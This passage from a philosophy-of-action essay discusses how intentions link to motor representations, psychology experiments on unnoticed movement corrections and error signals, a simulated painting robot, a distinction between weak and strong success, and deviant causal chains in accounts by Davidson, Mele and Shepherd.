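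Their own answer is that an intention can refer to an outcome by pointing to a motor representation of it. Someone can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map, and an intention could likewise have the content "do that". Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that a person has to know which line to point to, so we still need to know how an intention picks out the right motor representation.

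They suggest that people learn the connection by acting. A figure skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow is and still be unable to do one. A skater who can do it has an "executable" concept of the jump, which practice has linked to a motor schema. The schema stores the general form of the movement, and perception fills in the details on each occasion, such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow in a reach.

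Joshua Shepherd proposes instead that some intentions have both formats. He relies on experiments in which people reach for a target while a screen shows a distorted version of their movement. If they deliberately aim at a neighbouring target to compensate, their errors disappear at first, but then their movements begin to drift again, this time relative to the place they are aiming at. The intention to aim there seems to set the standard for the motor system's learning. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that close cooperation between two separate states could produce the same pattern.

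The drift is compatible with both proposals, since both allow an intention to influence motor learning. The account of learned schemas at least explains why understanding an action is not enough to perform it. It can also explain how a person opens an unfamiliar window, if she can combine schemas for turning, pushing and pulling that she learned elsewhere.

### Checking the result and the consequence

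The person may reach the handle accurately and open the window, but the room may stay hot. She can check whether the window is open and whether the room has cooled, but these checks work differently.

| | Result: the window is open | Wanted consequence: the room is cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Her intention | Her purpose |
| Usual timing | As she pushes and when the window stops | Minutes or hours later |
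| Evidence | What she sees and feels | The temperature, and grounds for thinking that the open window changed it |
| Remedy | Push harder, or turn the handle the other way | Turn on a fan, or give up the belief that an open window cools this room |

Someone who opens a window to cool a room can usually check the result, the open window, just by looking. The evidence for the consequence, the cooling of the room, is harder to interpret. If the room cools as the sun goes down, she can't tell from the thermometer alone whether the open window helped. She might compare the room with a similar one whose window is shut.

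The remedy depends on where the fault lies. She may free a stuck window by adjusting her push, but if the air outside is hot, she needs to change her plan, and perhaps a belief it depended on.

Agents commonly learn about results sooner than consequences, but this difference in timing is not essential. A man who adjusts a window until the room reaches 20 degrees may have to wait an hour to know whether he has achieved the result. Someone who flips a switch to turn on a light sees the consequence almost at once.

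### Corrections that people do not notice

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, tested how much people know about the corrections they make to their own movements. People traced lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid their right hand and showed them a line from a computer screen. In some trials the line matched what they drew, and in others the computer turned it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. To make a turned line look straight ahead, they had to steer their hand to the opposite side.

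They did so consistently. But when the experimenters asked after each trial which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had turned aside. Nine of them got the direction wrong and four got it right. In a second session, they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed instead of using words, and again they did poorly. This makes it unlikely that they knew where the hand had gone and merely had trouble describing it.

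People can also correct for a change before they know about it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe an experiment in which a target suddenly moved while people were reaching for it. The participants adjusted their reach without difficulty, but became aware of the change only almost half a second after the target moved.

Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, found that Blakemore and colleagues go too far in concluding that we are largely unaware of what our bodies are doing as long as we achieve what we intended. They asked 31 people in a brain scanner to steer a cursor straight to a target with a joystick, and deflected the cursor in 79% of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, the participants said whether there had been a deflection and how sure they were. They noticed 67% of the deflections, and also corrected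 for the ones they missed.

When participants said there had been no deflection, they were less confident if the cursor had strayed further from its path, so they had some information about errors that they did not report. Part of the contrast between the two experiments may arise because they asked different questions, since someone can sense that a movement went slightly wrong without knowing where her hand went.

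Fourneret and Jeannerod's results also bear on what an intention represents. Their participants knew that they were drawing a straight line, and did draw one on the screen, but many were wrong about the hand movement that produced it. If their intention had represented the hand as moving straight ahead, the movement would have gone against it. More plausibly, they intended to make whatever movement kept the line straight, much as people intend to move their fingers however tying their shoelaces requires. Their mistakes also limit what Anscombe calls practical knowledge, which may cover an action under one description but not under a more detailed one.

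### Early signs of error in the brain

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a negative change in voltage, called the error negativity or error-related negativity, soon after a person makes a mistake. Most researchers have studied it with choices between two buttons, according to *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, but Maurer, Maurer and Müller (2015) used a throwing task in *Neural correlates of error prediction in a complex motor task*.

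The researchers based the task on a British pub game in which players swing a ball on a string around a post to knock down a skittle. Participants turned a real lever with their forearm and lifted a finger to release a virtual ball. They could not correct the throw after release, and they saw the ball hit or miss 817 to 910 milliseconds later. They made about 400 practice throws, then returned on another day and made at least 400 more while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The researchers tested 29 people and analysed the data of 21, comparing clear misses with clear hits.

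On throws that missed, the voltage dipped sharply about 250 milliseconds after release, well before the ball passed the target. A second, broader dip followed and lasted until the outcome was clear. The researchers think that the first dip reflects a prediction based on motor commands and feedback from the arm, and that the second may come from watching the ball.

The evidence for the early dip is fairly weak. The difference between misses and hits was significant (*p* = 0.02), but the researchers chose the time window for the test after looking at the averaged data, which makes a significant difference easier to find. The ball was also visible from the moment of release, so sight may have contributed. The later difference was much clearer (*p* < 0.001).

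The experiment also illustrates the difference between results and wanted consequences. The three people with the longest runs of hits won 30, 20 and 10 euros. A participant could know within a second whether a throw had hit the target, but had to wait to find out whether she had won any money.

An early error signal does not show that the person is aware of the error. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, recorded muscle activity while people pressed a button with the left or right thumb, depending on the colour of a light. Sometimes the muscle of the wrong thumb was briefly active, but too weakly to press its button, before the person pressed the correct one. After each trial, the participants, who were psychology and neuroscience students and knew what to look for, rated how sure they were that this had happened.

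The 15 people whose data the researchers could analyse fully reported only about 32% of these partial errors. They reported one in just 1.6% of trials where there was none, so they may have been cautious and not reported some that they half noticed. They were more likely to detect a partial error when the wrong muscle was more active or when they took longer to correct the error.

According to Rochet and colleagues, earlier work had found that the error negativity occurs whether or not people notice a mistake, while a later positive signal occurs only when they do. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, also found no significant difference in the error negativity between noticed and unnoticed errors, but theta, a brain rhythm, was stronger for noticed errors. So the early processing of an error may be related to awareness in a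 way that the usual measure does not detect.

### A robot that knows when to stop

An intention must start an action, last through distractions, and end when the action is complete. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) shows how a network of simulated neurons could produce such intentions. The network controls a simulated robot, a vehicle with an arm, in a virtual world of coloured blocks. Some blocks are buckets of paint and others are canvases, and the robot's goal is to paint a canvas a certain colour.

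The network represents each intention partly by a node, which stands for a small group of neurons. In simplified form, the activation *u* of a node changes according to

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + *h* + *s* + *c σ*(*u*).

Here *s* is the input from the rest of the network, *h* is a negative resting level, and *τ* sets how fast the activation changes. The function *σ*(*u*) is close to 0 when *u* is below zero and close to 1 when *u* is above zero, so an active node adds about *c* to its own activation.

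Suppose that *h* is −5 and *c* is 3. An inactive node settles at *s* − 5, so it becomes active only when the input exceeds 5. An active node settles at *s* − 2, so it stays active until the input falls below 2. If a distraction reduces the input from 6 to 3, the intention persists, although an input of 3 could not have started it.

Each intention also has what Searle called conditions of satisfaction. Tekülve and Schöner turn these into a separate part of the network, which compares a predicted end state with what the robot perceives. For example, when the robot needs yellow paint, it recalls where it saw a yellow bucket and drives there. When it stops, it compares its position with the intended one. If they match, a "condition of satisfaction" node becomes active and ends the driving intention by inhibiting it. In the illustration, inhibition that reduced the input from 6 to 1 would be enough.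 This check takes place only when the vehicle is at rest, so it does not steer the vehicle.

Other nodes represent failure. In one simulation, the robot could not recall any canvas of the colour it needed. This failure ended its attempt to remember and started a search. The robot found an object of the right colour, but it was a bucket, so the robot kept searching until it found a canvas.

When the robot sprays paint, the network detects whether the canvas changes colour at that moment. It also represents the colour the robot is supposed to achieve. In the simulation, a blue canvas turned purple as intended, and the whole painting sequence ended. If the robot had been wrong about how the colours combine, spraying might have changed the canvas to a colour other than the intended one. The robot would then have needed to correct its belief. The network can do this because a belief that does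 not match what happens becomes inactive and the robot learns a new one.

The timing of the colour change also gives the robot some evidence that its spraying caused the change. This evidence is good if nothing else paints the canvases, but timing would be less reliable evidence for a person waiting for a room to cool.

Tekülve and Schöner call the model a toy example and describe its goals as trivial and static. The robot's desire is a fixed colour value, and the robot never has to decide what to want. The model therefore explains how a goal can start and organize a series of actions, but not how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another.

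## Weak and strong success

An agent who compares what happened with her intention and her purpose may find that she fulfilled one but not the other. The person who opened the window to cool the room may find that the window is open, as she intended, but the room is as hot as before.

An action succeeds *weakly* if the doing and its result come about as the intention represents them. It succeeds *strongly* if, in addition, the wanted consequences follow from the result. These are working terms based on von Wright's distinction between results and consequences, and they are not standard in the philosophy of action. A weak success can be difficult. Someone who wants to cool a room may need all her strength to open a window that damp has swollen shut, but she succeeds only weakly if the room stays hot.

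### The combinations

| What happens | Does she open the window as intended? | Does the room cool? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window opens and cool air comes in | Yes | Yes, because the window is open | Strong |
| The window opens, but the air outside is hotter | Yes | No | Weak only |
| The window jams, and her housemate turns on the air conditioning | No | Yes, because of the air conditioning | Neither |
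| The window jams, and nobody does anything else | No | No | Neither |

The air conditioning case is not a strong success, even though the person at the window ends up with the cool room she wanted. Her pushing achieved nothing, since the room would have cooled in the same way if she had stayed in her chair. Her desire only came true, which can happen to someone who does nothing, as when a person wishes for rain and it rains.

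Suppose instead that she gives up on the window and asks her housemate to turn on the air conditioning, which is a new action. If the housemate understands the request and acts on it, and the room cools, the request succeeds strongly, although the push did not succeed at all. A person can perform several actions for one purpose, and we have to assess the success of each separately.

The table leaves out one combination. Suppose the window opens onto hot air, and the housemate, who has not noticed, happens to turn on the air conditioning. The room cools, so both her intention and her purpose have come true. But she has succeeded only weakly, because the room cools in spite of the open window. Strong success requires the consequences to follow from the result, not just to occur alongside it.

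### What counts towards success

Side effects don't affect whether an action succeeds, so an action can succeed strongly and still turn out badly. If the open window cools the room but lets in street noise, opening it was a strong success, even though she may wish she had left it shut. Knobe's chairman succeeds strongly if his programme raises profits, whatever it does to the environment.

The same movements can also succeed to different degrees for different people. Two men might take turns at Anscombe's pump, one for his wages and the other to kill the household. If the household moves away before anyone drinks the water, the first man succeeds strongly when he gets his pay, but the second succeeds only weakly, since he has filled the cistern and killed nobody. Someone who dances just for the sake of dancing has no further consequence to achieve, so the question of strong success does not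 arise.

Weak success depends on how much the intention represents. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022), which builds on von Wright's theory, mentions an agent who opens a parcel but may fail to secure another end, that the parcel is undamaged, which does not follow from its being open. If she meant to open it without tearing it, she has not succeeded even weakly if it tears. If she meant only to get at the contents, she can rip it apart and still succeed.

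The paper also points out that an agent's action is often not enough to cause an outcome, because other agents act at the same time. Someone outside might lean on the window as she pushes, so neither kind of success is entirely up to her.

### Gelingen and Erfolg

German makes a similar distinction between actions that are *gelungen* and actions that are *erfolgreich*. The German philosopher Janich, in *Sprechen als vernünftiges Handeln* ("Speaking as Rational Action"), defines an action as *gelungen* if it carries out the agent's intention, within the limits of social custom or rules, and as *erfolgreich* if it achieves its purposes. He says we need both terms because an action can be *gelungen* without being *erfolgreich*. For instance, a legal move in chess need not lead to a win.

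Janich is mainly interested in speech. What someone says is *gelungen* if the listener understands it, and a slip of the tongue may prevent that. It is *erfolgreich* if the listener also responds as the speaker wanted, by returning a greeting, answering a question or agreeing with a claim. A request that the listener refuses is usually *gelungen* but not *erfolgreich*, because the listener has understood it.

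Janich adds that an author can find that a text has failed, but cannot intend it to fail. This also holds for comic actors who garble their lines deliberately. An actor who means to garble a line fails if he accidentally says it correctly, because his intention sets the standard, even when he intends something that would normally count as a mistake.

*Gelungen* is close to weak success. *Erfolgreich* is less close to strong success, because Janich's definition covers only whether the purposes are achieved, not how. Read literally, it would count a failed push on a window as *erfolgreich* if a housemate cooled the room. Ulkan (1997), in *Kommunikative und illokutionäre Akte*, uses the same pair of words for attempts to communicate and adds the missing condition that the listener must come to believe or do what the speaker wanted *because of* the attempt, and not merely by chance.

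### Meggle's definition

Meggle (2002), in *Communication and Rationality*, defines acting with an aim in symbols. He writes *D*(*X*, *f*) for "person *X* does *f*", *W*(*X*, *A*) for "*X* wants *A*" and *B*(*X*, *A*) for "*X* believes *A*". Then *X* intends to achieve *A* by doing *f* when

*I*(*X*, *f*, *A*) := *D*(*X*, *f*) & *W*(*X*, *A*) & *B*(*X*, *A* ↔ *D*(*X*, *f*)).

In words, *X* does *f*, wants *A*, and believes that *A* will come about if and only if *X* does *f*. The action is successful if this belief is correct, that is, if

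*A* ↔ *D*(*X*, *f*).

Let *f* be the person's push on the window and *A* the room's cooling. On the simplest reading, the double arrow means only that both sides are true or both are false. She has pushed, so the right side is true, and the formula is true whenever the room cools, even if the window jams and the room cools because the housemate turns on the air conditioning.

In a footnote, Meggle says that a full version of the formula would need real conditionals instead of a simple equivalence. The formula would then mean that the room would cool if she pushed and would not cool if she didn't. Her push would no longer count as successful, because the housemate would have turned on the air conditioning anyway.

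This version excludes too much, however. Suppose her push opens the window and cool air comes in, but the housemate would have turned on the air conditioning if the window had stayed shut. She cooled the room, even though it would have cooled without her push. As with the gust that raised the same difficulty for von Wright, the actual cause matters, and the definition of strong success is about what actually made the room cooler.

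Meggle's definition also requires a very strong belief. Someone who knows that a fan would cool the room just as well does not believe that it will cool *only if* she opens the window. Davidson's carbon copier does not even believe that he will get ten copies if he presses hard. Meggle says he deliberately considers only decisions under certainty, so his formula is best read as describing a confident agent who sees only one way to get what she wants.

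Meggle uses "aim" for both results and consequences. In his example, Xavier throws a stone at a window with three aims: to break it, to enrage Ms. Maier, who owns the flat, and to get even with her for complaining about him. The first is a means to the second and the second to the third, so Meggle calls getting even the primary aim. Suppose the window breaks, but Ms. Maier is pleased to have an excuse for replacing it. Xavier has then achieved only the first aim, which is a weak success. Ulkan calls an action partially successful when it achieves some but not all of its aims.

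Another of Meggle's examples has a longer chain. Little Callum wants to get at the jam and knows his mother is waiting for the postman. He tells her he thinks someone is at the garden gate. She understands him, believes him and goes to look, and he gets the jam. His plan depends on her understanding what he says without realizing why he says it. If she had understood him but stayed where she was, he would have succeeded in telling her something but failed to get any jam.

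### Getting what one aimed at, and getting it as expected

Success can also be graded by how an outcome comes about. The success is lesser if the aim is merely realised and greater if the action realises it in the way the agent expected. Plunze's definition of successful communication in *On the Logic of Communicative Acts* requires the greater success, since what the speaker does must bring about the intended outcome "in the manner expected". Ulkan has the same requirement for intentional actions in general, and says that an action was a mere attempt if the agent does not achieve her aim in the way she expected.

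This scale cuts across the distinction between weak and strong success, because we can apply it to results and consequences alike.

| | Merely realised | Realised through the action, as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The window is open | Her hand slips off the handle just as a neighbour pulls the window open from outside | Her push swings it open |
| The room is cooler | Her housemate turns on the air conditioning | Cool air comes in through the window she opened |

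If the neighbour opens the window, the person has not succeeded even weakly, because her intention represented her own push as opening it, and her push did not. So weak success requires more than the intended result occurring.

The expected manner cannot include every detail. Suppose she thinks a breeze will blow in and cool the room. There is no wind, but warm air flows out at the top of the window and cooler air flows in at the bottom. She was wrong about how it would work, but she still cooled the room by opening the window. Strong success therefore requires the cooling to follow from the open window, but does not require her to be right about how the air moves. Larger surprises are harder to classify, since an outcome can follow from what an agent did and still seem lucky.

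### Killing and searching

Nobody can open a window unsuccessfully, but people often search for things unsuccessfully. Plunze explains this by distinguishing two types of act, much as Gilbert Ryle and Anthony Kenny had done. *Result-defined* acts, such as killing someone, boiling water or opening a window, require a certain effect. If someone poisons a Martini and nobody dies, she has not killed anyone. *Goal-defined* acts, such as searching, lying or asking a question, require only a certain intention. If someone looks into a drawer to find her sunglasses, she is searching for them even if they are not there.

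Plunze supports the distinction by comparing sentences. "She searched unsuccessfully for her sunglasses by looking into a drawer" is normal. "She killed him unsuccessfully by poisoning a Martini" is bizarre, because "killed" implies that he died and "unsuccessfully" seems to imply that he didn't. Taking "unsuccessfully" to mean "unintentionally" does not help, because people do kill unintentionally and we readily say so. Plunze also finds "she killed him successfully" odd. That seems less convincing, since "she successfully opened the window" merely suggests that opening it was difficult.

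He argues that communicating is goal-defined. A woman waiting at Lisbon airport texts her husband that she will arrive in Paris at midnight. Her husband has heard that the airport in Paris is about to close, so he does not believe her. She has still communicated the time to him, but unsuccessfully, because she wanted him to believe it.

Plunze's second argument is that only goal-defined verbs work after "I hereby". A speaker can say "I hereby assert that it is raining", but not "I hereby convince you that it is raining". Christening a ship looks like a counterexample, because it seems to require a result, yet people say "I hereby christen this ship". In a case from Hartmann (1997, *Konstruktive Sprechakttheorie*), the christening fails because the bottle hits the hull without breaking. The comparison of sentences with "unsuccessfully" is better evidence for Plunze's distinction.

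A result-defined verb does not apply to an agent who fails to bring about the result. If she fails to open the window, we have to say that she tried to open it or pushed on it. Goal-defined verbs can describe what someone is doing before we know how it will turn out. The woman at the drawer intends to find her sunglasses, and will presumably stop looking when she does. If she never finds them, her action does not succeed even weakly, but she was still searching. Plunze points out that she was not merely *trying* to search. That would be true if, say, she could not get the drawer open.

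A result-defined act can still fail to achieve its purpose. If the air outside is hotter, the person at the window has opened it in vain. "In vain" differs here from "unsuccessfully" because it implies that she opened the window but it did her no good.

### Failing and still acting intentionally

When the window jams, the person has not opened it, but she pushed on it intentionally and in doing so tried to open it. Meggle's definition of acting with an aim allows for this, because *A* does not have to come about. He says the agent's beliefs must be correct for an intentional action to succeed, but not for it to be an attempt. On his view, we understand an action when we know the intention behind it, so we can understand her pushing just as well as if the window had opened. Similarly, Hartmann says of the failed christening that whoever threw the bottle certainly acted.

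In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described a more extreme failure. A patient who has no feeling in one arm closes his eyes. Someone holds the arm still and tells him to raise his hand to his head. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished to find that his arm has not moved.

His arm did not rise, so he did not raise it. But he seems to have done something, because he was following an instruction and thought that he had finished. It is natural to say that he tried to raise his arm. His muscles presumably pulled against the hand that held him, so he produced some output, though not the one he intended. If he had been completely paralysed, it would be less clear whether he had acted. Philosophers who think that trying is the only basic action would say that he had. But if every action needs a movement or some other output, he only had an intention that failed at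 the first step.

Some philosophers conclude that people also try when they succeed. The patient seems to contribute the same thing whether or not someone is holding his arm, so if he tries in one case, he tries in the other. We would not normally say that a healthy person who simply raised her arm "tried" to raise it. But "tried" suggests difficulty or failure, so this may be another remark of the kind Grice described, misleading but true.

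An agent's opinion does not settle whether an action succeeds. The patient thinks he has succeeded when he has failed, and the carbon copier doubts that he is making ten legible copies when he may well be making them. An agent's opinion does often affect what the agent does next. The patient, for example, has no reason to try again until he opens his eyes. Janich says that success and failure *befall* agents in their own actions. For example, a person can decide to try to open a window, but she cannot decide to succeed.

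The patient and the person with the jammed window may have made no mistake, since something outside them got in the way. In other cases, the person performs the action badly, as when people spill the water they are pouring, miss a ball or forget their lines. In *Failure and Success in Agency*, Heering uses such cases against the thesis that someone exercises an ability to do something only if she succeeds in doing it. He argues that we can understand these mistakes only as poor exercises of that same ability.

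An actor who gets a line wrong and an audience member who never learned it both fail to say the line, but only the actor makes a mistake in reciting it. A defender of the thesis could reply that the actor successfully exercises smaller abilities, such as speaking clearly and remembering the other lines, but not the ability to recite this one. But then it is hard to explain why his words, which might form a perfectly good sentence, are a mistake *in reciting the speech*. Heering gives the simpler explanation that the actor is reciting the speech, but badly.

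Lampus argues that a mistake is possible only if the agent is doing something intentionally, and that this action cannot itself be the mistake. This cannot apply to every sort of mistake, since a person can be mistaken about the date while doing nothing at all, but it is plausible for mistakes in action. If the walker who took a wrong turn on her way home had been wandering with no route in mind, the same turn would not have been a mistake.

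### Where the standard comes from

An action can succeed or fail only by some standard. Hartmann uses this to distinguish actions from mere behaviour. He says it makes no sense to describe someone as having successfully stumbled or failed in an attempt to grow.

He adds that behaviour cannot succeed or fail *in the same sense* as action. The qualification is needed because a heart can fail, and a blink can come too late to keep out the dust. Their functions set a standard for them. A car's cruise control also meets a standard when it holds the speed the driver chose. So meeting a standard does not show that something acts intentionally. For weak success, the standard must be the agent's own representation of what she is doing, and that representation must guide her.

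An outcome may match what someone wants without being her success. Suppose a person goes to bed wishing that the room were cooler. In her sleep she flings out an arm, which knocks the window open, and the room cools. She has not succeeded in opening the window, because no intention guided her arm. For the same reason, she would not have failed to open the window if her arm had hit the wall.

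## Intended outcomes that come about by luck

A sleeper who knocks her window open hasn't succeeded in opening it, because no intention guides her arm. In other cases, an agent does have an intention, and it causes exactly what it represents, but by such an odd route that the outcome seems an accident. Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain, and it is harder to say what is missing in these cases.

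### The climber and the nephew

In 1973 Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

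Pacherie notes that one could deny that the climber has an intention, since Davidson mentions only a desire and a belief. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) retells an example of Alfred Mele's that removes this doubt. A philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets him, and his hand starts to shake uncontrollably and knocks over the glass.

Roderick Chisholm had published a similar case in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. While he is driving, this desire agitates him so much that he loses control of the car. It hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but the killing was an accident.

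A causal theorist can exclude these cases by saying that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", but then has to say which ways are right. According to *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* (Löhrer 2006), Davidson believed in 1963 that he could do this without circularity, but by 1978 he no longer did.

### Before and after the movement

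In the climber's case, the accident happens between his mental states and his movement. In another of Davidson's examples, it happens after the movement. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally but did not kill the victim intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like the climber's "primary deviance" and cases like this one "secondary deviance".

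Chisholm's nephew is like the climber if his agitation makes his hands jerk the wheel. Löhrer describes a version in which a killer driving into town to shoot his victim runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the victim. If the killer was steering just as he meant to, the accidental part is that his victim was the person on the road.

Primary deviance threatens the definition of weak success. The philosopher's hand moves and the glass falls over, as he intended, and his intention caused both. If weak success required only this, he would have succeeded weakly. Secondary deviance threatens the definition of strong success. The gunman fires his gun as he intended, and the death he wanted follows from the shot, so he seems to have succeeded strongly. (If he would have gone on firing until the man was dead, the death is the result of his action rather than a consequence, and the stampede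 threatens weak success as well.)

The person at the window could be lucky in either way. The thought of waking a sleeping baby might make her hand jerk and push the window open. Or she might open it normally, with a bang that startles her housemate into falling against the air conditioning switch.

### Matching the plan

Mele and Paul Moser proposed in 1994 that an agent acts intentionally only if she follows her plan. This condition accounts for the wild pigs case, since the gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet. It also accounts for the case of the startled housemate. What happens need not match the plan in every detail, such as exactly how the air moves.

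The requirement does not help with the climber, and Pears's *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions* explains why by comparing two people. A gunman misses his enemy, but the noise gives the enemy a fatal heart attack. A resentful servant wants to break an expensive vase, and wanting this makes him nervous, so he drops it. The gunman meant to stop his enemy's heart with a bullet, so what happened does not match his intention. But an intention to move one's hand does not normally specify what should happen in the body beforehand, so the servant's nervousness does not conflict with any plan he has for moving his hand.

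Pears considers whether agents have a general intention about these earlier events. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine intends the mechanism to work in whatever way will deliver a box of matches, without knowing how it does so. Perhaps the servant similarly intends whatever will make his hand open. But an intention this general would not exclude his nervousness, which did make his hand open.

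A very simple plan can also succeed by luck. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a bad baseball player who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, intending to swing hard and hit a home run, and does exactly that. Everything goes according to plan, but he has almost no control over where the ball goes.

### Direct causation

Mele also proposes that an intention to act now must cause the movement directly, so that nervousness cannot come between them. Searle's answer is similar. On his theory, the climber does not act, because he has no intention in action that makes his hands open. Pacherie considers this only a partial solution, because we still need to know how an earlier intention must be connected with the intention in action.

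Löhrer reports Scott Sehon's objection that a deviant chain has no more physical gaps than a normal one. The philosopher's nervousness is itself a physical state, and a continuous series of events in his nerves connects it to the movement of his hand. Mele answered by imagining beings whose motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, turns each immediate intention into specific instructions for the muscles. Nervousness carries no such instructions, so if it loosened such a climber's grip, he would not be acting.

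However, George Wilson pointed out that nervousness can help people do what they intend. Löhrer mentions athletes who need the excitement of a competition to perform at their best, and choir singers who need the tension of a concert to stay in tune. The singers' intention works partly through their nerves, but they still stay in tune intentionally. Mele could reply that a singer's brain also sends precise instructions to her throat. That is plausible, but then it matters that the movement reflects what she intends, not that the intention causes it directly.

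### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

John Bishop made this idea more exact in 1989. On his account, an agent exercises control only if her movements would have differed to match a wide enough range of different intentions. The climber fails this test because his nerves would presumably have loosened his grip in the same way if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he would not have released the rope differently if it had been stickier.

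Sehon's counterexample is a baseball pitcher who intends to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71, since his control is not that fine. A defender of sensitivity can ask for a rougher match between intention and movement, but that does not help with a case from Erasmus Mayr. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, so he cannot wiggle them faster or more gently. Another man cannot wiggle his ears, but he intends to, and by a fluke his intention makes them wiggle. Only the first man wiggles his ears intentionally, even though neither man's ears would have moved without his intention and neither man could have produced a different wiggle by intending one.

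### Guidance

The definition of an intention already requires it to guide the movement, which excludes the climber's case. His desire triggers the loosening of his grip but does not guide it. If he had felt the rope slipping too fast, he could not have slowed it.

Sehon objects that guidance need not be constant. A pianist may play a run so fast that her intention to play it stops having any effect before she reaches the end, but we would not say that she played the last notes unintentionally. One can answer that lower-level guidance continues, since motor representations can shape her finger movements while she thinks about the next page. But this answer does not cover throwing a ball, because people can hit a target intentionally even though they don't guide the ball after letting go of it. Guidance can therefore help with primary deviance, but we still need something like a match with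 the plan for what happens after the movement.

The word "guide" may also hide the original problem. Shepherd makes this kind of objection to Wayne Wu, who argues that an intention controls an action by directing attention, so that the agent picks out one target and one response from the many available. Wu says the link through attention must be "appropriate". But a freak event could interfere with this link too, and we would then need to know what makes it appropriate. Similarly, a fluke in someone's nervous system might send her muscles the right corrections.

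### Control as repeatable success

When a success looks lucky, we wonder whether the person could repeat it, and Shepherd builds an account of control on this thought. An agent has control over carrying out a plan to the extent that she would succeed repeatedly, even if circumstances varied. To find out how much control Frankie has, we keep his intention the same and change other things slightly. The ball might arrive one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be a little more tired. He would nearly always miss in these cases, so the home run was luck.

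Control comes in degrees, and how much someone has depends on what we count as success. In one of Shepherd's examples, a man throws 100 darts at a bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His success rate is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, but 0.82 for getting within five inches.

Shepherd then uses control to say what a non-deviant chain is. An agent's plan causes her behaviour non-deviantly when three conditions hold:

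1. Her behaviour matches the plan about as well as it normally would in circumstances of this kind.
2. It comes about by a route that leads to such a match often enough in those circumstances.
3. The plan is one of its causes.

How often someone succeeds depends on which circumstances we consider. Suppose someone is anxious but well rested, and he usually fails when he is anxious but usually succeeds when he is rested. To decide which circumstances to consider, Shepherd starts from the actual situation, including both the anxiety and the rest, and varies it in the ways it might really have varied.

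On this account, the climber's nervousness is a deviant route if it would often have made him grip harder or merely tremble instead. Similarly, a shot that misses by a mile rarely kills its target by stampeding wild pigs. The first ear-wiggler can wiggle his ears whenever he likes, but the second could not do it again. The account therefore covers deviance both before and after the movement, which none of the other repairs does alone.

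It also has some surprising implications. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. Any movement will make it fall, and its whole plan is to make itself fall. Shepherd accepts that whatever it does is a non-deviant way of carrying out the plan, because some successes are easy.

A harder case is a climber who is unnerved whenever he intends to let go of something, so that his hand opens. His intention now causes the movement with perfect reliability, and he seems to meet all three conditions. But he still does not seem to let go intentionally, since his hand would open even if he changed his mind a moment after forming the intention. This is a reason to keep the requirement of guidance as well. For weak success, the intention should guide the movement in a way that would work again.

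Ernest Sosa disagrees with Shepherd about what reliability can achieve. In a case based on one of Sosa's, an archer called Robin shoots at a target around a bend. A strange wind blows the arrow off course, and then its tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on course. Sosa holds that a success must *manifest* the agent's competence, and that we recognise this by intuition without being able to define it. He compares this to a fragile glass that is about to hit the floor when a ray powerful enough to shatter iron destroys it. The glass's breaking does not manifest its fragility. Shepherd thinks that intuition misleads us about Robin. We imagine that the wind could easily have blown differently, and if that is true, Robin was lucky. But if the wind and the tree always work together like this, they are part of how arrows reach that target, and Robin hits it intentionally.

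### Skill and luck

Shepherd defines skill partly by control, but a skilled agent also needs good plans. A basketball player might always make exactly the moves he plans, though the moves rarely help his team. He is skilled at those moves but not at basketball. If the same player trips while trying to get past an opponent and happens to stumble past him, he has achieved his goal with very little control.

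An intended outcome can still depend on luck when nothing deviant happens. Mele and Moser describe Mike, who will win $20 if he rolls two dice and gets anything except a double six. His chance of winning is 35 in 36, or about 97%. He wins, but Mele and Moser deny that he avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. Shepherd compares him with a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws but sometimes misses despite doing everything he can. Since most actions include some part that the agent cannot influence, Shepherd sees no reason to treat the dice differently. Practice made the player reliable, while anyone could roll the dice as well as Mike, but Shepherd considers this difference inessential.

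Whoever is right about Mike, he succeeds strongly. He rolls the dice as he intends, and he wins because of the roll, in the way he hoped to. So does someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win, and wins. Her odds were terrible, but this is how people win lotteries. Shepherd similarly says that if an agent succeeds only 4% of the time, the successes need not be deviant if they come about by the same route as the failures. So strong success should exclude strange routes but not long odds. This means an agent can succeed strongly without bringing about the outcome intentionally. The lottery winner did not win intentionally, and Shepherd's account of intentional action implies this too, since it requires a plan that reliably leads to the outcome.

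### Does deviance refute the causal theory?

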